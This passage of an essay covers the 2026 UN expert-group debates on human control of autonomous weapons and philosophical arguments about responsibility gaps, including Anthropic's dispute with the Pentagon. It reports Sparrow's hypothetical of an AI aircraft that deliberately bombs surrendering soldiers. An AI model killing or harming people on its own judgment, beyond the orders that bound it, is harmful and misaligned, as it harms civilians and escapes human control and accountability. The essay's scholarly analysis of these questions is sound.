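During the final session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the Chair offered a revised paragraph. It began by stating that compliance with the law requires "control and human judgment". Human beings would exercise this control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript made by speech-recognition software, records the debate that followed.

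Israel welcomed the new order. It argued that presenting "human judgment and control" as a single idea invites people to think that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel wanted to count judgment that people exercise earlier, when they design the weapon, plan the mission and decide to launch. Britain argued that a state controls its armed forces and their equipment through many mechanisms, only some of them human, but that the judgment the law requires must stay human. Australia supported the change because it regards control and judgment as a means of obeying the law, not a separate obligation. Japan supported it too.

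Pakistan objected that only people can draw the boundary of a search area, limit its duration or set a target profile. If a text says "human judgment" but "control" without "human", readers may conclude that a machine could control itself. Sri Lanka was concerned about trials, because a court convicts a commander of a war crime based on what he intended and knew, which becomes hard to show if control is only a technical matter. Norway feared that the human role will shrink as people delegate more tasks to machines unless the text keeps that role in view, but it would accept the new word order if the rest of the paragraph kept the substance. China also preferred the old word order.

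Finland's statement later in the same debate suggests that Pakistan's worry is about more than grammar. Finland observed that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack, and added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could still abort it. This would be useful, but if a government may count that ability as control, the officer who launches the weapon has less to do.

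The adopted report appears to rule out that reading. Days after its adoption, Italy described the agreed human element as something that people exercise "directly or indirectly", and France was satisfied that the report reaffirmed human control over these weapons. So the sentence about human beings seems to have survived. Several delegations and campaigners kept using the old word order when they described the new text.

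### How late can a person still decide?

The word "indirectly" probably matters more than the order. Sri Lanka called it a loophole because it would let an army reduce control to programming the weapon before a mission. Norway had a narrower complaint, that the condition about determining compliance in the Chair's paragraph suggested one judgment before launch is always enough. Norway accepted that it sometimes is, but argued that the law also requires constant care to spare civilians, which can mean judging again when circumstances change. Pakistan added that the determination could replace control, because a state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards.

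Ireland proposed that people must also keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds, and that it seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway had made a similar proposal but denied that it implied constant control. In Norway's reading, if the law requires a fresh judgment at some moment, a person must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon then.

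Norway's version deals sensibly with the ship's gun in case 2 and the munition in case 4. The gun fires at missiles for a few seconds, and nothing a sailor could learn in that time would call for a new legal judgment. The munition flies for six hours, during which the soldiers leave the bus. If the officer learns this in the second hour, the law requires a new decision, and an officer without a radio link cannot carry it out. Under the Chair's wording, the officer could answer that the attack looked lawful at launch.

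The United States recognised the problem of long delays between a person's judgment and a weapon's effects. It suggested listing measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, but only "to the extent feasible". Feasibility is also the law of war's usual standard for precautions. In case 4, it is unclear whether a radio link counts as infeasible if the army bought a munition without one. The phrase does not settle whether feasibility depends on the weapon the officer has or on the weapons the army could have chosen.

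### Safeguards or suggestions

Delegations also disagreed about whether states must take the listed measures. The ICRC told the Group that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, though not necessarily direct control over the weapon, and that the listed measures are the minimum needed to control those effects. The measures set no maximum area or time, so an army can adjust the details, but it should not be able to skip any of them. Israel wanted the list to begin with "where appropriate", and Australia could not accept wording that required the measures in all circumstances.

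The United States took a position between these. It considers three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects (including harm to civilians), and steps to limit that harm. It found one of the Chair's phrases too weak because the phrase required only that people be able to limit a weapon's effects, whereas the law requires them to do so when necessary.

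The most concrete item under dispute was the number of engagements, meaning how many attacks a weapon may make before a person authorises more. Denmark welcomed the Chair's decision to drop it. Norway and Nigeria wanted it restored, and Norway called it a very practical way to keep results in line with what the commander intended. Article 36 and its allies had wanted something similar when they insisted on control over *individual* attacks. The item would not affect a munition that destroys itself on its first target, but it would matter a great deal for a swarm or a drone carrying several missiles.

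The phrase a government preferred was a poor guide to the limits it would accept. China argued for human control as the core of the paragraph, but then asked the Chair to delete the limits on scale, duration and area and keep only those on types of target. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre on the law of war at West Point, describes China's approach as a rhetorical commitment to human control that leaves ample room for interpretation. The United States disliked the phrase but offered more detailed wording than China for several of the safeguards.

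### What fell out before adoption

On 3 September, with about a day and a half left, the Chair circulated a revised draft. He had deleted a paragraph that, in the December version, told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the UN transcript of that day, some delegations could not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. The Chair therefore left the matter for future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this, and Belgium and Switzerland warned against weakening the text further.

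More cuts followed. Human Rights Watch says they included references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

The four technical terms were not in the December draft and were added in 2026. Campaigners valued them because a commander cannot anticipate what an unpredictable weapon will do. The Chair acknowledged that some delegations did not accept the terminology of one paragraph as agreed language in the law of war, and he tried to save the paragraph by explaining what it meant. A weaker requirement survived, that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons *can be* understood. The Chair had introduced the words "can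 be" himself on 3 September, arguing that nobody can guarantee that a person actually understands. This is true, but an army can test whether its officers understand a weapon, and the officer in case 4 who misread "99 per cent accurate" would fail that test.

Israel had found it confusing to mix legal and ethical assessments in the measure about the chain of command. The United Arab Emirates was willing to keep the mention of ethics, but did not want anyone to derive new legal duties from it. Their concern was reasonable, since a soldier cannot obey an ethical consideration that nobody has specified. But the deleted words were the only ones among the control measures that referred to anything beyond existing law.

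The rule against a weapon changing its own mission seems to have been dropped in the final hours of the talks. On the afternoon of 4 September Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters. Several days later France listed limits on such changes, along with legal reviews of modified weapons, among the elements missing from the report. The United States, Israel and China had all objected to the rule. Israel argued that software may lawfully update itself within limits that people have set beforehand. That argument is reasonable for navigation or evading enemy fire, but it does not justify letting a munition enlarge its own search area.

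Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version narrowed the relevant law from all international law to international humanitarian law. The Chair's summary mentions "international law applicable in armed conflict", wording the United States had proposed. Norway thought this wording would still cover human rights law wherever that law applies in war, so the loss may be smaller than campaigners fear.

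Neither the Chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's account of gains and losses mentions dignity. The Group last approached the subject through ethics and the Martens Clause, and the reference to ethics has since been removed.

### Agreement on words

Governments can agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it means. Hours before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control. It added that wherever the report uses "must", the word reflects only each state's existing obligations. This matters because Türkiye never joined the 1977 protocol that spells out the duty of precaution. Türkiye also said that the Group's work should not become the basis of a binding treaty.

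Russia explained its position the following week at a meeting to prepare the CCW's review conference, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It accepted that human control is an important element in complying with the law, but said each state should choose the forms and methods of control. An inspector would then have to accept whatever arrangement the inspected army had chosen. At the same meeting, the United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance, Austria said the outcome fell well below its expectations, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying judgment and control in practice.

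| Text | Words for the human role | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | "human-machine interaction" | Interaction in various forms, at various stages of a weapon's life | Not binding |
| US directive, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Weapons that let commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force | Binding policy inside the Pentagon |
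| Draft, December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Listed measures that states "should" take | Provisional |
| Group's report, September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Human control, direct or indirect, to comply with the law | Not binding |

The Group did make progress on which weapons the definition covers. Under the Chair's recorded reading, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designer intended. A drone that can find and attack targets alone therefore counts even if its maker intended an operator to approve each strike, as the maker of the Kargu-2 says of its drone. The Chair also clarified that the exception for a "specific group of targets" covers a particular formation that the people planning the attack have identified themselves, but not a category within which the weapon picks out the objects to attack, such as "military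 trucks" in case 4. This makes it harder for a government to claim that choosing a category amounts to choosing the targets, though it doesn't settle what a brigade should do when the tank formation has scattered by the time its drones arrive.

### Two more years

Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, France, Germany and 37 other parties called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the 128 parties in favour of starting negotiations. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument. That vote does not bind the CCW, however, and the number of supporters makes little difference there because decisions need every party's consent.

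The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the new mandate, so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

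Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a significant achievement, though the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. She says in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that the path to a binding instrument is "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both are right, because the mandate goes further than the earlier one, which asked only for a set of "elements", but commits no government to accepting the result. Until that changes, each army decides how much control is enough, within the existing law of war and its own policy.

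### A supplier sets a limit

In early 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, tried to set a stricter standard by contract. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI models were not reliable enough to run them and proper safeguards did not yet exist. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but objected to a company dictating how the armed forces make operational decisions.

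Both sides had a point. A maker knows its model's weaknesses better than a general does, and engineers don't have to sell a component for a use in which they expect it to fail. But unlike a company, a government answers to voters and courts for how it fights. A contract is also a fragile way to protect civilians, because its rules stop applying when the army changes supplier.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. OpenAI, a rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Under its published wording, OpenAI's models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy directive has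 never required a human in the loop, so the clause gives no more protection than the directive does, and a new directive could change what the clause means.

Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. Both were interim rulings about how the government had treated a supplier, and neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs.

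Anthropic's limit was also narrower than it may appear, because it covered weapons like the munition in case 4 but not the target lists of case 3. Claude was working on such lists inside Maven when the war with Iran began, one day after the president's order.

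## Who is to blame when a machine picks the wrong target?

People disagree about who was to blame for the strike on the school at Minab, but few people would say the deaths were no one's fault. That claim is harder to dismiss in case 4, where a loitering munition hit a bus that the officer who launched it had never seen. Some philosophers argue that as weapons become more capable, an investigator could learn every fact about such a strike and still find no one it would be fair to blame.

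Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, set out three widely accepted conditions for blaming someone. First, the person must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Second, they must have had control, meaning that they did the act or caused the result. Third, they must have known, or ought to have known, that the act was wrong or would have unacceptable results. Excuses usually deny control or knowledge. A driver who faints at the wheel had no control, and a nurse who injects a drug that somebody else mislabelled did not know about the error.

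A drone pilot who watched families board the bus and then fired would meet all three conditions. The officer in case 4 is a moral agent, but did not choose the bus and did not know that the munition would attack it. If both excuses are valid, nobody may be to blame.

People speak of a *responsibility gap* when nobody is to blame for a harm but they think somebody ought to be, usually because a soldier who had done the same thing would be. When lightning kills a hiker, there is no gap, because nobody ought to be to blame.

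### Machines that learn

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004, in an article about learning machines in general. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave and under what conditions. If it goes wrong under those conditions, the maker is at fault, and if the operator uses it outside them, the operator is. But when a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour comes to depend on what it has encountered since it left the factory, so the maker can no longer specify that behaviour and the operator can no longer predict it. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to take responsibility for what it does, and that a society must therefore either do without these machines or accept that no person will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

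The munition in case 4 uses a fixed target profile, so the argument hardly applies to it. But suppose a later model updates its profile after every mission. From weeks of strikes, it has learned that vehicles that often stop to let groups of people on and off tend to carry troops, so it attacks the bus. Neither the engineers nor the officer taught it this rule or knew it had learned it. Matthias's argument depends on weapons of this kind, which the ICRC considers likely to be unlawful.

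### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no malfunction or confusion about orders. The aircraft's artificial intelligence understood the situation and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when there is no pilot.

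1. People can fight a war justly only if somebody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. When a truly autonomous weapon kills wrongly, its programmers do not fairly bear that responsibility.
3. Neither does the commander who sent it.
4. Neither does the machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He says that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody has to accept responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. There is also a practical reason, which is that a court cannot enforce the rules of war without a defendant. Sparrow allows for accidents, but he thinks that a weapon which *typically* leaves nobody responsible is unfit for war. He makes the same objection to anti-personnel mines, because the people who lay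 them don't decide who will die.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army became responsible when it used the weapon anyway. Even if they gave no warning, they may not be to blame, because a machine that learns can do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

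Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, and for many weapons Sparrow agrees. A commander who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells will land off target and accepts that risk. The autonomous weapons of 2007 seemed to him no different. But he thinks that if a machine really chooses its own targets, its orders influence what it does without settling it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the person who gave them. (Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept this responsibility in advance.)

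To blame the machine, we would have to be able to punish it. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this is punishment only if the robot suffers in a way that could move us. If we punished it and then learned that it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would only put one person at risk instead of another. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes Sparrow's claim about punishment, but no weapon in service comes close to meeting his test.

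Sparrow uses child soldiers as a model for what lies between a tool and a person. A child with a rifle can follow a plan or abandon it, so the adults who gave the order do not fully control what happens. Yet the child is too young to bear responsibility for a killing. Sparrow expects machines to reach this in-between state and stay there for the foreseeable future. An army that uses them must then either leave no one to blame for wrongful deaths or punish an officer for something the officer could not control, and both are unjust.

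Sparrow doubted that requiring a person to approve each strike would solve the problem for long, because battles are getting faster and enemies jam radio links. He added that a pilot who fires at whatever an AI system marks as hostile raises the same question about blame. Nearly two decades later, staff at Central Command relied on Maven in much this way.

### Between a tool and a person

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks that a weapon only carries out people's orders. He denies that there is a middle region between being a moral agent and not being one. If a weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it bears its own share of responsibility, and we should also worry about its rights. If it is not, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they knew, or should have known, what it might do and could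 have acted differently. Any remaining harm is an accident, no different from a shell that misfires for a reason nobody could have foreseen. Robillard thinks talk of a responsibility gap does damage because it gives designers and officers a reason not to examine their own conduct.

The choice is too stark, because a guard dog has aims of its own and yet is not responsible for anything. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such beings minimal agents, which can decide and act but cannot respond to moral reasons, and they note that philosophers usually put autonomous machines in this class. The middle category is therefore coherent, but Robillard's conclusion does not depend on denying it. A farmer who lets loose a dog he has trained to attack strangers cannot excuse himself by saying that the dog chose whom to bite.

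Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's own example, child soldiers, against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children carried out. The children's partial independence does not excuse him, just as a learner driver's partial skill does not excuse someone who hands over the car keys and walks away. Simpson and Müller accept that there are real gaps in responsibility. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. Kony's case is different because he armed the children himself.

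Joseph Kony is guilty of what his child soldiers did, so an agent's partial independence does not by itself shield whoever deploys it. But Kony's guilt is easy to explain because arming a child is wrong from the start. An officer who launches a munition that the army has tested and approved, in an area where scouts have seen enemy trucks, may have done nothing wrong, so Kony's case does not show that somebody is always to blame.

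### Controlling a risk

Leveringhaus thinks the people who deploy these weapons bear more responsibility than the gap argument implies. They cannot know that the munition will hit a particular bus, but they know it may do something unexpected, and they expose everyone in the area to that danger.

On the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's strict definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order. The officer in case 4 did not control the destruction of the bus in this sense, because on a similar day the munition might have found a truck first. But the officer did control whether vehicles in those 100 square kilometres faced the munition at all. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random.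 The killer's lack of control over which victim dies does not excuse him.

The killer wants somebody to die, but the officer did not want to hit a bus, so Himmelreich adds the case of a commander who sends mountain rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the rescue is risky. The climber and one ranger die. The commander may have been right to try, but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise to the ranger's family.

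Himmelreich's officer controls little more than the launch, which every officer controls with every weapon. Himmelreich accepts that control is only part of what makes someone responsible. Whether the officer also deserves blame depends on the size of the risk, what the officer knew about it and what reason there was to take it. Under the invented figures used earlier, a search by many munitions over 100 square kilometres for six hours had a 70 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack. An officer who knew this could hardly call the attack on the bus an accident. If careful tests had put the chance at one in 10,000, most people would excuse the officer.

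Miller (2025) reaches a similar view using an example close to case 4, in which a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one and nobody can intervene. Politicians and commanders are responsible if they used the weapon when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators with the same knowledge share the responsibility. Miller also points out that unpredictability comes in degrees. An army can stop a weapon from learning during a mission, give it a small warhead and a short range, and use it only where civilians left long ago. With such limits, the officer can form a reasonable idea of the risk, which is necessary for fair blame.

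### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller accept that even a careful army will sometimes kill the wrong people, but they deny that this makes the weapon wrong, so they reject Sparrow's first premise. They compare the weapon to a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to withstand what they can reasonably expect, because one that could withstand anything would use up money that people need elsewhere. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys such a bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a machine ought to have its *tolerance level*. Governments should set this level, engineers should build to it, and soldiers should use the weapon only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the consequences. But if everyone does their part and the weapon still kills a civilian in circumstances beyond the required level,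 nobody is to blame.

An investigator cannot tell from a single deadly strike whether the munition met its standard. Simpson and Müller give the example of Mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. If regulators tolerate hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug meets that standard without a count of the others. Likewise, after a bus is destroyed, the army would have to examine the munition's other strikes.

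The bridge is an imperfect comparison because drivers choose to cross it and benefit from it. The bus passengers did not choose the risk, and the munition protects the soldiers of the country attacking them. Simpson and Müller answer this objection by comparing ways of sharing a risk. The first three rows below come from the philosopher James Lenman, and Simpson and Müller added the last.

| Policy for 20 million people | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
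|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Cut the risk for most, raise it for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half, halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

The policy with 11 expected deaths seems wrong, even though it saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, because it makes a million people less safe for the benefit of others. The last policy treats people unequally, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can work like the last policy, because the attacker's soldiers face no danger and the enemy's civilians face less than they would from human soldiers. If *r*₁ is a civilian's risk of unjust death from an all-human force and *r*₂ is the risk from a force with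 autonomous weapons, *r*₂ must be smaller than *r*₁ and as small as the technology allows. Where both conditions hold, they say, the civilians have no complaint about how the risk is shared. They would regulate these weapons rather than ban them.

This argument is strong if human soldiers would otherwise carry out the same attacks. But in case 4 the enemy's jamming may have kept piloted drones out of the area. Without the munition there might have been no attack there that day, and *r*₁ for the passengers would then have been close to zero. The fair comparison is with what the army would have done without the weapon, which nobody can check afterwards. Simpson and Müller warn that such weapons might make it too easy to go to war, but they treat this as a separate objection, although the same problem arises for a single mission. They also leave open whether *r*₂ will be smaller, which Arkin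 expects and Sharkey denies.

### Many people, each with a part

Looking for one guilty person can mislead, because armies rarely act through one person. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the chain of command, which already divides responsibility between decision makers at different levels and limits what each may do. Schulzke argues that when an autonomous weapon operates within this system, its creators and their civilian and military superiors remain responsible.

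Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) argues that the difficulty is how many people are responsible. He uses "responsibility" to mean *answerability*, the duty to explain oneself when those harmed ask. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything right. His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if he shrugged and called it bad luck. The parents may ask what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

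A small contribution is enough for this kind of responsibility. Kiener also argues that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed, each is fully responsible for the death. In the bus case, the engineers who wrote the recognition software, the testers who passed it, the staff who chose the area and the officer who launched the munition would all owe the families an answer.

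This partly meets Sparrow's demand that relatives learn why a person died. It does not establish whom a court should try, and it could leave the families with many explanations and nothing else. Kiener's example of the driver is also controversial. Another philosopher, David Shoemaker, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think that much of the debate about machines repeats such older disagreements over what responsibility is, and that researchers talk past each other because they leave their assumptions unstated. This seems true of Sparrow, who looks for someone it would be fair to punish, and Kiener, who looks for people who owe an explanation. An investigation of the bus might find several people who owe an explanation but nobody who deserves punishment.

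This situation arose in large organisations long before anyone built a learning weapon. When many people contribute to a strike, each lapse may be too small to deserve serious blame. In *Uncovering the gap* (2025), Llorca Albareda argues that the supposed gap comes down either to this "problem of many hands" or to the question of whether a group can itself be responsible. On the second question, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks report that the philosopher David Copp finds it implausible that nobody is to blame when an organisation has done wrong and all its members have good excuses. He concludes that the organisation is to blame. Blaming the army as a whole would close many such gaps, though it would not give Sparrow an individual to put on trial.

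### The wish to punish

The families may want more than an explanation. People who suffer a serious wrong look for someone to punish, but when a machine causes the harm, neither the machine nor any person may be a fitting target. John Danaher, who posed the earlier choice between a fallible soldier and a more accurate machine, called this problem the "retribution gap" in 2016. He feared that as machines caused more of the harm, people would turn on scapegoats or lose faith in the law. In IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, he urged philosophers to learn from legal doctrines that might provide someone to hold responsible.

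In case 4, the officer could become a scapegoat. The officer's name is on the launch order, while only their employer knows which engineers tested the munition badly. A court under public pressure might convict the officer because the officer is easy to find. But a wish to punish does not make anyone guilty, and if the strike really was an accident, the families are in the same position as people who lose someone in an earthquake. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how victims of such harm can make sense of what happened to them. It gives an important role to reactive attitudes, which are feelings, such as resentment, that people have in response to how others treat them.

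Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and whoever chooses may carry the guilt for life. Letting a machine choose could spare people that burden. The officer who must decide whether to attack ammunition trucks beside a clinic faces such a choice.

Danaher claims this only for some choices, and killing in war is a poor candidate. An officer who expects to feel guilty about the patients has a reason to wait until the trucks move. Letting a machine decide would remove both the guilt and that reason to wait. The officer would also have chosen to let the machine decide, and the families could still ask about that choice.

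### What remains of Sparrow's argument

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that there are any responsibility gaps, because they think no blame is ever missing. If everyone involved has a good excuse, nobody ought to be to blame, and what happened was an accident. If somebody could have prevented it earlier, that person is indirectly to blame, like the drunk driver in the earlier example of tracing. They think the problem with a weapon like the learning munition is a *control gap*. The munition has the power to destroy vehicles but lacks the ability to respond to moral reasons that anyone with such power should have, and it lacks even a good imitation of that ability. This gap exists before the munition harms anybody, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that people have a duty to narrow it until the risk is acceptable. Meaningful human control is one way to do this, and safety engineering and social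 control are others.

Looking for control gaps has the advantage that an army can do it before a launch. But it does not quite answer Sparrow, who objects to a weapon that regularly turns what would have been crimes into accidents. A soldier who shoots surrendering men can be put on trial, but if a learning munition does the same and everyone who built and used it was careful, there is nobody to try. Someone can agree with Veluwenkamp and Hindriks about each strike and still object to a weapon with this effect.

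The strength of the objection depends on how often everyone really was careful. Wood and Rebera explain why ignorance may be a better excuse with opaque systems than with older weapons. Users may not know what kinds of mistake such a system can make, so they cannot write limits into its orders to prevent them. Himmelreich replies that everyone knows weapons make mistakes. That is true but too general, because an officer deciding whether a launch is reasonable needs some idea of how often the weapon errs and in what surroundings. If nobody has measured this, the people who approved the weapon are to blame for negligence. If testers measured it honestly and the enemy then changed tactics in a way nobody expected, the first wrong strike may be nobody's fault.

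Sparrow's argument therefore does not show that using autonomous weapons is always wrong. By his own account it does not apply to weapons like the Harpy, and it applies to learning weapons only where reasonable testing and care have failed to reveal the danger. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) makes a related distinction by replacing the single idea of a responsibility gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". After making his argument, Sparrow turned to the idea of respect for the people such weapons kill, in *Robots and Respect*.

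DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI can make commanders easier to hold to account, because a system can record what information it used and which options it rejected, while a frightened soldier's reasons are often lost. It argues that the real ethical problem is machines that are not predictable enough. Such a record would have helped at Minab, where investigators had to work out who had relied on what. It would help less with a learned rule, since a log can show that the munition gave the bus a high score without showing why. In case 4 there may be no log at all, because the munition has no radio link and destroys itself on its target.

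A record matters most after the first mistake, because every munition with the same learned rule may attack the next bus it meets. Once the army knows about the first strike, it can no longer plead ignorance, and whoever orders another launch before anyone has found the cause is to blame for what follows. Commanders who could send a drone to look at the wreckage, but choose not to, are also responsible for not knowing what their munitions hit.

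## What could responsibility mean where blame fits nobody?

Suppose an inquiry into case 4 finds that everybody did their job. The engineers tested the loitering munition honestly, the staff studied the traffic, and the officer had a good reason to launch. The munition still destroyed a bus full of civilians. If nobody was careless, then no one deserves blame, but the passengers' families may still have claims against somebody, because blame is only one of the things people mean by responsibility.

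Whether Kiener's lorry driver was responsible for a child's death depends on which of five meanings "responsible" has. He caused the death but does not deserve blame for it. In Kiener's view, he owes the parents an explanation. Depending on the country, he or his insurer may also owe them money. Before the accident, he had a duty to prevent it, which he met by checking his brakes and watching the road.

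The same five questions arise about the bus. Several people and one machine helped to cause the passengers' deaths, but the machine can be responsible only in the sense of having caused them. Miller points out that a volcano can also cause deaths, and that an AI-run weapon is no more able than a volcano to bear moral responsibility. Blame, explanation, repair and the duty to prevent further deaths can belong only to people and the institutions they run.

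### Four gaps

Most of the debate about autonomous weapons has concerned one responsibility gap, the lack of anyone to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone who dealt with the munition in case 4 has a good excuse |
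| Moral accountability | People who can explain to others what they did and why | A learning munition attacks the bus because of a rule that neither the officer nor the engineers can state |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain themselves to a body that can question and judge them | After the strike on the school at Minab, the Pentagon's inquiry stays unpublished |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | An officer launches without understanding what "99 per cent accurate" means |

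Only the culpability gap requires everyone involved to have an excuse. At Minab there may well be people to blame, but the public still lacks a full account of what they did. Conversely, if nobody deserves blame for the attack on the bus, the army can still explain it and compensate the families.

Software widens the public gap by moving decisions to people the public cannot see. When one official handles a case from start to finish, a citizen knows whom to question. Once a program prepares the decision, much of the discretion passes to the engineers who wrote it and the analysts who supplied the data, some of whom work for private companies that are not accountable to voters. A parent from Minab would have to find out which of several databases held the error, who maintained it, and why a correction in one never reached another. This can happen even when people understand how the software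 works, because a secret contract or a division of work within an office can hide a decision just as well as opaque software can.

The gap in active responsibility arises before anyone gets hurt, and it takes two forms. Some people do not realise they have a duty, like a manager who thinks preventing misuse of her product is somebody else's job. Others know their duty but cannot fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully but fail to because they had too little training or could not resist pressure from their superiors.

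They also criticise Simpson and Müller, who would excuse everyone if a weapon met a reasonable standard of reliability but still killed a civilian. Their objection is that people still dispute whether anyone can set such a standard for AI, as engineers do for bridges. The criticism is fair for a weapon that learns, since its behaviour may change after testing. It is weaker for a weapon with a fixed target profile, because testers can count how often the weapon mistakes a bus for a truck.

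### Volunteers

Where blame fits nobody, perhaps someone could agree to take it. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a senior commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever the army's autonomous weapons do, in exchange for the prestige of the post. They called this "blank check" responsibility. One of their analogies is a patient who accepts the risks of an operation by consenting to it.

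Kiener objects that nobody can make blame fit by agreeing to it. Suppose a general signs an agreement to accept blame, and the munition then hits the bus. If the general was at fault, the families can blame the general without the signature, and if not, the signature doesn't make the general blameworthy, just as people do not become hateful by announcing that they deserve hatred. Criminal law does sometimes punish people without proof of fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, whereas a conviction for killing a busload of civilians would carry a terrible stigma. It might be fairer if generals were free to refuse to sign, but then perhaps nobody would sign, and the gap in responsibility would remain.

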